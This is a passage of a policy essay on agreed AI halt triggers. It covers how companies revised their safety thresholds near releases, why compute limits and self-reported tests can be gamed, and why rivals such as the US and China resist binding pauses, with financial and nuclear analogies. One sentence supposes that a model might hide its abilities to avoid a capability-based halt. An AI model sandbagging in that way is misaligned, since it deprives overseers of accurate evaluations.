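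Suppose that an opportunist instead hides 30 percent of its positive results. This removes true and false positives in the same proportion, so the probability of danger after a reported positive is still 67 percent, and rivals can still believe a company that admits a bad result. They have less reason to believe one that reports a good result, because the share of real dangers that go unreported rises from 10 to 23.5 percent, and the probability of danger after a negative result rises from 1.2 to 2.7 percent.

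### Rules that changed near a release

Rival AI companies have no shared halt trigger to use against one another. The documented cases involve companies' own rules, which companies are tempted to keep from being triggered.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard required Anthropic to protect these models against theft, and had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The new version excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider under a state's influence. Days later the company applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It promised in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

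In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the changelog cites no new finding to explain why Anthropic accepted it that week. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had corrected an excessive requirement or discovered that it was not ready to comply.

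A second change came shortly before a release in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set a threshold for models able to "significantly help threat actors" make new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. On 26 May the company rewrote the threshold. A model now had to substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording was stricter in one respect, because it covered weapons with effects only comparable to those of COVID-19.

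Fourteen days later Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. It judged that the model did not cross the new threshold, though this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. That is close to the April wording, but the April threshold also required a far worse catastrophe, so Mythos 5 might not have met it either. Anthropic said the revised threshold tracked the threat better. Crossing it would have required wider protections, but the company had not promised to halt.

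Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July. The April version required progress to reach double the rate expected without AI's help, and the July version added that it must also reach double the fastest past rate. Suppose that progress once ran at 1 unit a year, that it would now have slowed to 0.5 without AI, and that AI has brought it back to 1. This meets the April threshold but not the July one, which would require a rate of 2. Anthropic's reason for the change was that AI might only be offsetting a slowdown, which would be no reason to expect runaway acceleration.

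A critic could reasonably find the July change suspicious, because it came about a month before the risk report in which Anthropic put its acceleration just below a factor of 2. But Anthropic declared the tougher threshold met in November, which it would be unlikely to do if it meant to keep raising the threshold to avoid meeting it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that some of the company's requirements had changed when they became inconvenient. He still thought it more honest to abandon a commitment openly than to rewrite it silently just before a release.

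Weak and late testing leaves less of a public record, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that in some tests it had failed to use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

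A 2026 dispute over the Mythos model shows how hard it can be to prove a delay. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had published a required discussion of the model's risks too late. A commenter replied that the policy covered internal use and general release, but had no category for giving a model to a few outside organisations, which is what Anthropic had done.

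OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI could therefore gain from an alarming assessment of a competitor's model, even if that competitor never had to stop. A shared trigger with the same clause would reward developers for exaggerating a rival's danger and relaxing their own safeguards at the same time.

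OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. By 18 August OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It also announced changes to the framework that defined the level. Axios noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company released the model two days later.

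Little suggests that OpenAI tried to stop the trigger from firing. It publicised the result and accepted costly delays. But it decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after the first warning. A rival that had agreed to stop under the same framework would have been relying on a text that OpenAI already planned to change.

### When a computing limit stops measuring danger

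Even though an evaluator can count operations, a developer can stay below a limit on computing power and improve its model in other ways. The limits in the draft treaty on superintelligence have the same weakness. Anthropic's rules on when to repeat its tests show this difficulty. From October 2024, the company required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training.

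If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow fourfold in about 15 months even if the number of operations the company used stayed the same. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in operations alone would not fire.

Effective compute tracks danger more closely than raw compute does, but someone has to estimate how much training methods have improved, and the developer knows most about that. A company that would have had to stop a training run just below a raw compute limit could instead avoid the trigger by underestimating the improvement.

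In the same update, Anthropic removed a rule that it must use 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out the model's abilities, and another that required a sixfold safety margin. It explained that new research can make specific methods outdated. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. These are good scientific reasons, but the changes leave a rival with fewer numbers to check.

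### China's circuit breakers

A trigger can also change the behaviour it measures. China's stock-market regulators discovered this in January 2016, when they introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in prices and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On the first day, 4 January, trading stopped at around 13:13 and prices plunged again as soon as it resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). CISI's *Circuit breakers* reports that on 7 January the market was open for only 29 minutes before the breakers stopped it. The regulators suspended the rule after four days.

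Traders can set off a halt without anyone falsifying a price. If the market has fallen 4 percent, people who fear a halt have reason to sell before it stops them from selling, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it and finds that prices become more volatile near a threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data agree with the model but cover only American futures between 2013 and 2020.

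The Chinese evidence is mixed. Wang, Kim and colleagues examined 4 and 7 January and concluded that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price discovery. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday prices, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds, and concluded that China still needed circuit breakers. The breakers tripped on only two days, in a market that was already falling, so it isn't possible to tell from this case how much of the selling they caused.

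An AI trigger with an early warning below the halt threshold could invite a similar rush. If a halt applied only to unreleased models, a company whose model had just reached the warning would have reason to release it quickly. The drafters could prevent this by covering every model that reached the warning, released or not. There are also few AI developers, and a training run lasts much longer than a share sale, so an evaluator with inside access has a better chance of noticing the rush in time.

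Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the American study, told MIT Sloan that regulators should set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and should look for direct evidence of disorder as well as falling prices. The American circuit breaker fired four times in ten days in March 2020, although Chen found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning. Similarly, a capability score that often jumps for harmless reasons would cause frequent halts if its threshold were too low.

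### Greece and the 3 percent limit

European Union rules limit governments' annual deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). National authorities report the figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so each government supplies the data that could show it has exceeded the limit. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) shows how Greece's reported figures changed.

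| Year | Greek deficit as first published | Figure in October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.6 percent of GDP | 2.9 percent |
| 2007 | 2.8 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 2008 | 5.0 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 2009 | 3.7 percent (planned) | 12.5 percent (planned) |

Greece's deficit for 2007 was first reported as 2.8 percent, just below the limit, and was revised to above it after Eurostat's visits uncovered errors. This is consistent with a government trying to stay under the limit, but it does not prove intent. The Commission attributed the change in the 2009 figure to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, so only part of it can have come from bad reporting. investingLive reported that in November 2010 Eurostat put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent, more than five times the limit.

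The Commission found stronger evidence of manipulation in how officials had compiled the figures. Greece's statistical office had reduced the hospital debts shown in its own survey, and the accounting office had supplied wrong data that made the deficit look smaller. Officials sometimes exchanged figures by telephone, with no written record. The Commission concluded that the Greek authorities had deliberately misreported figures in 2009.

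It also found a questionable change in the opposite direction. Between 2 and 21 October 2009, just after an election brought in a new government, the finance ministry told the statistical office to add 2.5 billion euros of hospital debt to the 2008 deficit. The ministry gave no evidence that the debt belonged to that year. This entry accounted for about half of that month's increase in the 2008 figure. A new government can benefit from making its predecessor's record look worse, much as a company can benefit from making a rival's model look more dangerous.

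The final 2009 figure led to a longer dispute. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund, took charge of Greece's new statistical agency in August 2010 and sent Eurostat the corrected figures that November. Some of his employees accused him and other officials of artificially inflating the deficit, and prosecutors brought charges in 2013, according to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece's former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). Greek Reporter writes that an appeals council later rejected those charges for the second time, with one member dissenting.

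A court nevertheless convicted Georgiou in 2017 of violating his duty because he had not put the figures to a vote of the agency's board. Xafa argues that statistics are obviously not a matter for a board vote (*The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, 2025). In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that his trial had been unfair (Amstat News, *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*, 2023).

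The evidence favours Georgiou's figures. The American Statistical Association's *Eight Years of Government Persecution of Greek Statistician* (2021) counts 18 occasions on which Eurostat checked and accepted the data and their method. But Eurostat alone made those checks, and commentators at Energia.gr accused it of approving the figures too carelessly. It had also approved Greece's 5 percent figure for 2008, a decision the Commission later regretted. A second organisation able to repeat the calculation would have given sceptics a better answer.

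The numerical limit was clear throughout, but the rules for checking the figures were weak because they assumed that governments would cooperate in good faith and did not provide for fraud. Eurostat visited Greece ten times after 2004 and publicly questioned Greek figures five times, but it had no power to audit them.

### Better measurement and its price

One remedy is to require several measures. Suppose a halt requires positive results from at least two of three independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the probability model. If nobody tampers with the tests, meeting that requirement raises the probability of danger to 94 percent. If an opportunist can turn 30 percent of the negatives positive in one test, the probability is still 84 percent, but it falls to 45 percent if the opportunist can do so in all three. Adding tests therefore helps most when different evaluators run them.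 Mohseni also advises against making a halt depend on capability alone, because that rule gives a capable model a reason to hide its abilities.

Real tests often share the same faults, so the gain would be smaller than these figures suggest. The rivals would also have to agree on three tests and a way to combine them. A company that met two criteria could argue that the third was the one that mattered, and each additional test would give it another chance to do so.

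Secret test questions make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, so memorisation could not easily explain its ability.

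A rival that must halt because of a secret test cannot check whether the questions were fair. The evaluator could deposit a sealed copy of the questions with a neutral party before testing and publish it afterwards. This would prove that nobody had changed the questions to suit the result, but each set could be used only once. Later sets might also be harder or easier, in which case their scores would not be comparable.

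Random audits discourage weak testing because a developer cannot know which results an auditor will repeat. An auditor would need the power to arrive without notice and inspect the underlying records, which Eurostat lacked. Employees can help by reporting tests that outsiders would never see. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports of violations and to protect those who make them. Since July 2026 it has had to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. The change strengthens secrecy but leaves fewer potential witnesses.

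The penalty needed to deter false reports depends on the chance of detection. If a false report is worth 10 units to a company and audits uncover one in five, the penalty must exceed 50 units to make cheating unprofitable. If audits uncover half, a penalty over 20 units is enough. Spending more on audits thus allows milder penalties, which rivals are more likely to accept and enforce.

Those penalties must apply to tampering but not to honest mistakes. Even a trusted test gives false alarms, so penalizing every mistaken report would discourage evaluators from reporting. But tampering is harder to prove than error, and proving it raises the questions of motive that an agreed trigger was supposed to avoid. Georgiou's years in court show that a government can punish someone for a figure that official checkers have accepted. An evaluator who reports that a powerful company must stop needs protection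 from that company and from any government that wants it to continue.

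## Why rivals refuse triggers that bind them too

Even with an honest evaluator and an exact test, a halt trigger achieves little if the companies and states that matter refuse to agree to it. Premise 5 assumes that rivals will accept a trigger that binds them too, but whether they do depends largely on who has to stop when it fires.

### Who has to stop

A halt could apply only to the developer whose model crosses the threshold, to every developer that signed, or to every developer that trains models with more than a fixed amount of computing power.

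Suppose company A leads, B is four months behind, and C is ten months behind but uses much less hardware. All three advance at the same speed. A's model meets the trigger, and the safeguards that would end the halt take eight months to build.

| Who stops | B's distance behind A afterwards | C's distance behind A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only a developer that crosses, and A shares its safeguards | 0 months | 2 months |
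| Only a developer that crosses, and each builds its own safeguards | 4 months | 10 months |
| Every signatory | 4 months | 10 months |
| Developers above a computing limit that covers A and B | 4 months | 2 months |

If only a developer that crosses the threshold has to stop, A stops first. B reaches the threshold four months later and waits there. When A finishes its safeguards and shares them, A and B resume level, and C arrives two months later without having to stop. A will therefore dislike this rule, and B and C will favour it. But if every company has to build its own safeguards, each stops for eight months in turn and A keeps its lead, so the rule gives A a commercial reason to keep its safety research secret.

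If every signatory stops, the halt preserves their order, as in the earlier break-even example. A has the most reason to accept, while C has the most reason to refuse because it must stop although its own models are ten months from the danger. But companies can still buy chips and build data centres during the halt, so a rival with more money or electricity could resume at a faster pace than before.

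A computing limit helps C, which keeps working and overtakes B. Between states, the effect depends on how high the limit is. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a high limit would mostly stop American companies. A limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty would stop leading Chinese developers too.

These figures assume that followers can advance without the leader. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that developers outside the United States may depend heavily on what American models have publicly shown to be possible. If half of C's progress depended on such demonstrations, C would gain only four months on A during an eight-month halt. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release builds on American models.

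### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

On 6 December Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if a "truly global, verifiable pause" included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was worth trying, though International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as rating the chances "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long.

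In November Amodei had called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that included China would address that concern. The two statements therefore conflict less than they seem to.

He thought a global slowdown was more realistic than a pause. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies. Export controls on chips, better laboratory security and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) would slow China enough for democracies to do this without falling behind. China would also slow itself somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party politically, and the two sides would negotiate limited restraints such as incident hotlines.

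The calculation behind this plan, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they are six months ahead, they can give up six months, or nine if export controls set China back by another three.

The same calculation looks much less attractive from Beijing. Export controls, which make the plan easier for Washington to accept, would hold China back whether or not it agreed, while American companies would slow down only as far as they could without losing first place. In September Amodei promised that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, hoped that democracies would secure a "commanding lead" by then.

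Chinese commentators made the charge of pretext in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that fast-improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for international trade, blamed American zero-sum thinking but also said, "We need coordination, especially among major economies."

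Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". A state newspaper's choice of experts is good evidence of the public response an American proposal would face, though only weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in private.

Leavy (2026), a British commentator, made the opposite accusation in the same week, in an article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both accusations could be right, because a halt that stopped only American companies would help China catch up, while one that stopped everybody would help the United States stay ahead.

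Around the beginning of September, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published two conditions for talks, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes in translation. The first is that the two countries distinguish a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". The second is that the United States prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". A supporter of advance triggers could accept both, since the first requires criteria that separate danger from advantage and the second requires a rule that binds the country that wrote it.

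The think tank argued that Washington had already largely met the second condition. The US government had kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and arranged a controlled release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while exempting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The think tank proposed that the two governments start with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat and widen it over time. It also suspected that Beijing most feared an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model. If so, Beijing would have good reason to prefer a halt that applied only to the developer that crossed the threshold.

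Neither Trump nor Xi wanted a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) gathered forecasts from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis. Kevin Allison expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Party. He was roughly right, since the September summit produced an incident channel and a regular dialogue. Emily Otto saw common ground on control, because either country would frantically try to stop an AI system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction.

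The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was similarly doubtful before the summit, although its full title adds "Don't count them out either." Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) also called a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

### Trading pressure for restraint

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argued that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The subtitle presents this as an exchange in which Washington would hold back its pressure if Beijing accepted restraint.

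A threat works by making refusal worse for the state that refuses. A state that expects to lose 3 units by signing will refuse if it loses nothing by refusing, but will sign if it would lose 5. Amodei's position is harder to use this way because he wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". A government that intends to keep its controls whatever happens cannot offer to lift them in return for a signature.

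China can make threats too. Zichen Wang, a research fellow at a Beijing think tank, told Domino Theory that China's control of rare earths, metals that many industries need, had balanced America's power over chips. "If Washington can weaponize chips", he said, China can do the same with its own advantage. If carrying out an American threat would hurt the United States as much as China, Beijing might reasonably doubt that Washington would do it. Bauschard points to a worse possibility, in which China concludes that an overwhelming American lead will soon leave it no chance to act, and so acts first, perhaps against Taiwan.

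Pressuring a rival to sign also weakens the protection against a charge of pretext. A rival that signs under threat has not shown that it finds the criteria fair. When the trigger later fires against it, the rival can say that it never freely accepted the wording.

### What a refusal shows

There are often good explanations for a refusal other than that the state cares more about winning than about safety. A state may fear that inspectors will steal its secrets. It may doubt, with some precedent, that the other side will comply. Elly Rostoum, one of the fellows whose forecasts Lewis and colleagues gathered, said that little remained of the mid-2010s agreement in which the United States and China promised to stop hacking each other. Or it may believe that the trigger favours whoever wrote it, as Ma believed of the American proposals.

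How much a refusal proves depends on the offer. Suppose that a rival is equally likely to be an opportunist, which wants to race whatever the danger, or a worried party that would accept fair terms. Faced with intrusive inspections and a competitor's criteria, the opportunist refuses 90 percent of the time and the worried party 60 percent. A refusal then raises the probability that the rival is an opportunist from 50 percent to only

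0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 percent.

If the drafters revise the terms until a worried party would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the refusing party is an opportunist to 90 percent. A party that wants to expose opportunists therefore has to offer terms that a worried party could accept.

Counteroffers also help show whether a rival's objections are sincere. A state that fears inspection can suggest a less intrusive kind, and one that objects to a threshold can propose another. A rival that rejects every version without suggesting its own gives stronger grounds for suspicion, although an opportunist can keep making proposals it knows the other side will reject.

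### "We stop if they stop"

Many statements in 2026 were conditional or sounded conditional. In his December post, Amodei said what he would support if China joined, which makes it a real conditional promise, at least for Anthropic. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a prediction about China, and it doesn't commit the United States to anything if it proves wrong.

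Two real conditional promises can still fail to produce a halt. If each side promises to stop if the other does, both keep their word whether both stop or neither does. Which outcome follows depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose one company's results are as follows, and its rival's are the same.

| | The rival stops | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops | 4 | 0 |
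| The company carries on | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each company values a joint halt at 4, carrying on while its rival stops at 3, both carrying on at 2, and stopping alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 4p and carrying on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. It should therefore stop only if p is above two-thirds. A company that is 60 percent confident that its rival will stop will carry on, even though it would prefer that both stopped.

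The requirement becomes much harder to meet with more companies. Suppose there are five, and a single holdout would spoil the halt. If a company thinks each of the other four has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 66 percent, just below two-thirds. This partly answers a question raised on the AI Impacts blog about why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all call AI a huge risk, don't simply agree to pause together. Each may want to pause but lack enough confidence that the others will. The four can talk, though, and talking should raise that confidence if the results in the table are right. But talking is not enough if carrying on alone is worth more than a joint halt, because each then has a reason to cheat.

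Rivals can avoid waiting for each other to commit first by making each promise depend on the other's signature. A promise such as "We will stop on 1 March if you have signed the same promise by then" lets both sides commit before either has stopped. Treaties do this with a clause that brings them into force only when enough states have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States rejected it in 2001, but Russia's ratification in 2004 met the condition, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

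A demanding entry-into-force clause can delay an agreement for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. An AI agreement could instead take effect once its signatories control a certain share of computing power. On the United Nations panel's estimates for the largest supercomputers, a requirement above 25 percent would give the United States a veto, and one above 85 percent would give China one too. A lower requirement would let a halt begin without one of them, which is what each fears.

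### An offer from the side with the bomb

The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system of control was working. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

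The order of these steps mattered most. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have kept knowledge of how to build more that the Soviets lacked. In AI terms, everyone would have stopped at once and the leader would have stayed ahead. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out controls. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

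Under each proposal, the other side would give up its advantage first. While the commission debated, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet refusal has several possible explanations. Moscow had reason to fear inspection of a closed country, and to expect unfavorable decisions from an authority where countries friendly to the United States held a majority. But in August 1945 Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have refused any terms that kept him from getting one. The refusal doesn't show which explanation is right, because Baruch never offered terms that a merely cautious Soviet government would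 have found easy to accept.

Competition over AI in 2026 was more even than the nuclear competition of 1946. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A rival that close can hope to be ahead when a trigger fires, as Stalin could not in 1946. But the gap in hardware is much wider, so an American proposal to freeze computing power would meet an objection much like Gromyko's.

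### Refusal after signing

In 2003 France and Germany refused to accept the consequences of a trigger they had helped to write. They had agreed to the EU's 3 percent limit on deficits in the 1990s, and Germany had pressed hardest for strict enforcement. By then both were running deficits of about 4 percent. Nobody seriously disputed the figures, and EU finance ministers had formally found that each country had broken the limit.

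That autumn the European Commission asked the ministers to order both governments to make further cuts. Such an order was the last step before possible fines. On 25 November the ministers declined and put the procedure on hold. An order needed two-thirds of the votes of the countries that used the euro, weighted by size. Each government could vote on the other's case but not on its own. In Germany's case, France and Italy held 20 of the 60 votes, and 21 were enough to block the order.

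The European Court of Justice ruled in July 2004 that the ministers had broken the procedure by suspending it in this way. But it did not force them to adopt the Commission's proposals, and in 2005 the governments made the rules more flexible. Portugal, a much smaller country, had already raised taxes and cut spending to get back under the limit.

This case counts against the argument for advance agreement because most of the argument's premises held. The governments had fixed a numerical limit before they knew who would exceed it, the measurements were good enough, and everyone had signed. The trigger failed because the parties kept the power to decide what happened after a breach, and the two largest offenders could help each other. If five AI companies had to vote on whether to begin a halt, two whose models had crossed the threshold would have the same reason to cooperate.

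Opportunism again explains only part of the refusal. France and Germany argued that cutting spending in a weak economy would do more harm than the deficits. Romano Prodi, the Commission's own president, had called the pact stupid a year earlier because it was so rigid. Precise rules leave less room for biased interpretation, but they also give signatories a respectable reason to refuse to comply when a rule produces a bad result.

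The EU later reversed the default for some penalties, so that a fine the Commission recommended would take effect unless enough governments voted against it. This still depended on the Commission being willing to recommend a fine, and in 2016, when it could have done so for Spain and Portugal, it recommended that they pay nothing.

### What might persuade a rival to sign

Each inducement suits a different reason for refusing. Sharing the benefits helps most with a rival that fears permanent second place. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes this in "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability, while banning rapid self-improvement so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. Beijing might accept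 because the plan would answer the Chinese complaint, but Washington would probably refuse because the leader would have to give up the advantage that Amodei promised to protect.

Compensation can work when the cost of joining is easy to calculate. China joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1991 and India in 1992, but only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer members. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them another reason to join. A similar fund could pay AI developers for data centres left idle during a halt. It could hardly compensate a state for losing a chance at military superiority, because that chance has no agreed price.

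An expiry date can make a one-sided bargain easier to accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, initially ran for 25 years. Most states accepted it, and in 1995 the members made it permanent. An AI agreement would need a much shorter term, because companies' rankings can change in months. But when it expired, whoever was stronger by then would get better terms, which is the same problem Forethought saw in scheduled reviews.

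Exit clauses raise a similar problem. The same treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. A developer with that right could leave an eight-month halt after three months. Drafters could allow exit at other times but require members to complete any halt under way before leaving. Kokotajlo's plan goes further, because if the agreement broke down, the computing power built since it began would be destroyed, perhaps by a kill switch that a rival controls. This would reassure a state that feared its competitor was using the agreement to prepare to race ahead, but a state worried about false accusations would see the switch as a threat to its data centres.

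Verification addresses doubts about compliance, and it doesn't require trust. The blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and still helped to build a system of nuclear checks that has lasted over fifty years. It need not be perfect either. Suppose that a joint halt is worth 4 to a company and unrestrained competition 2, as before, but that cheating while others stop is worth 10. If inspectors discover the cheating after a fraction f of the halt, and everyone then resumes, the cheat gets

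10f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 8f.

This is less than 4 if f is below one quarter, so in a twelve-month halt, inspectors would have to discover cheating within three months. If cheating were worth only 5, they would have eight months.

Detecting cheating faster usually requires more intrusive inspections, which some rivals refuse. Kokotajlo would publish the research done in the largest training data centres, including training methods, but keep data centres that serve customers private. That would protect users' secrets but expose the developers' most valuable ones. A state that fears espionage more than cheating might accept slower detection in return for less intrusive inspections, but only if the restraint is so mild that a rival would gain little by breaking it.
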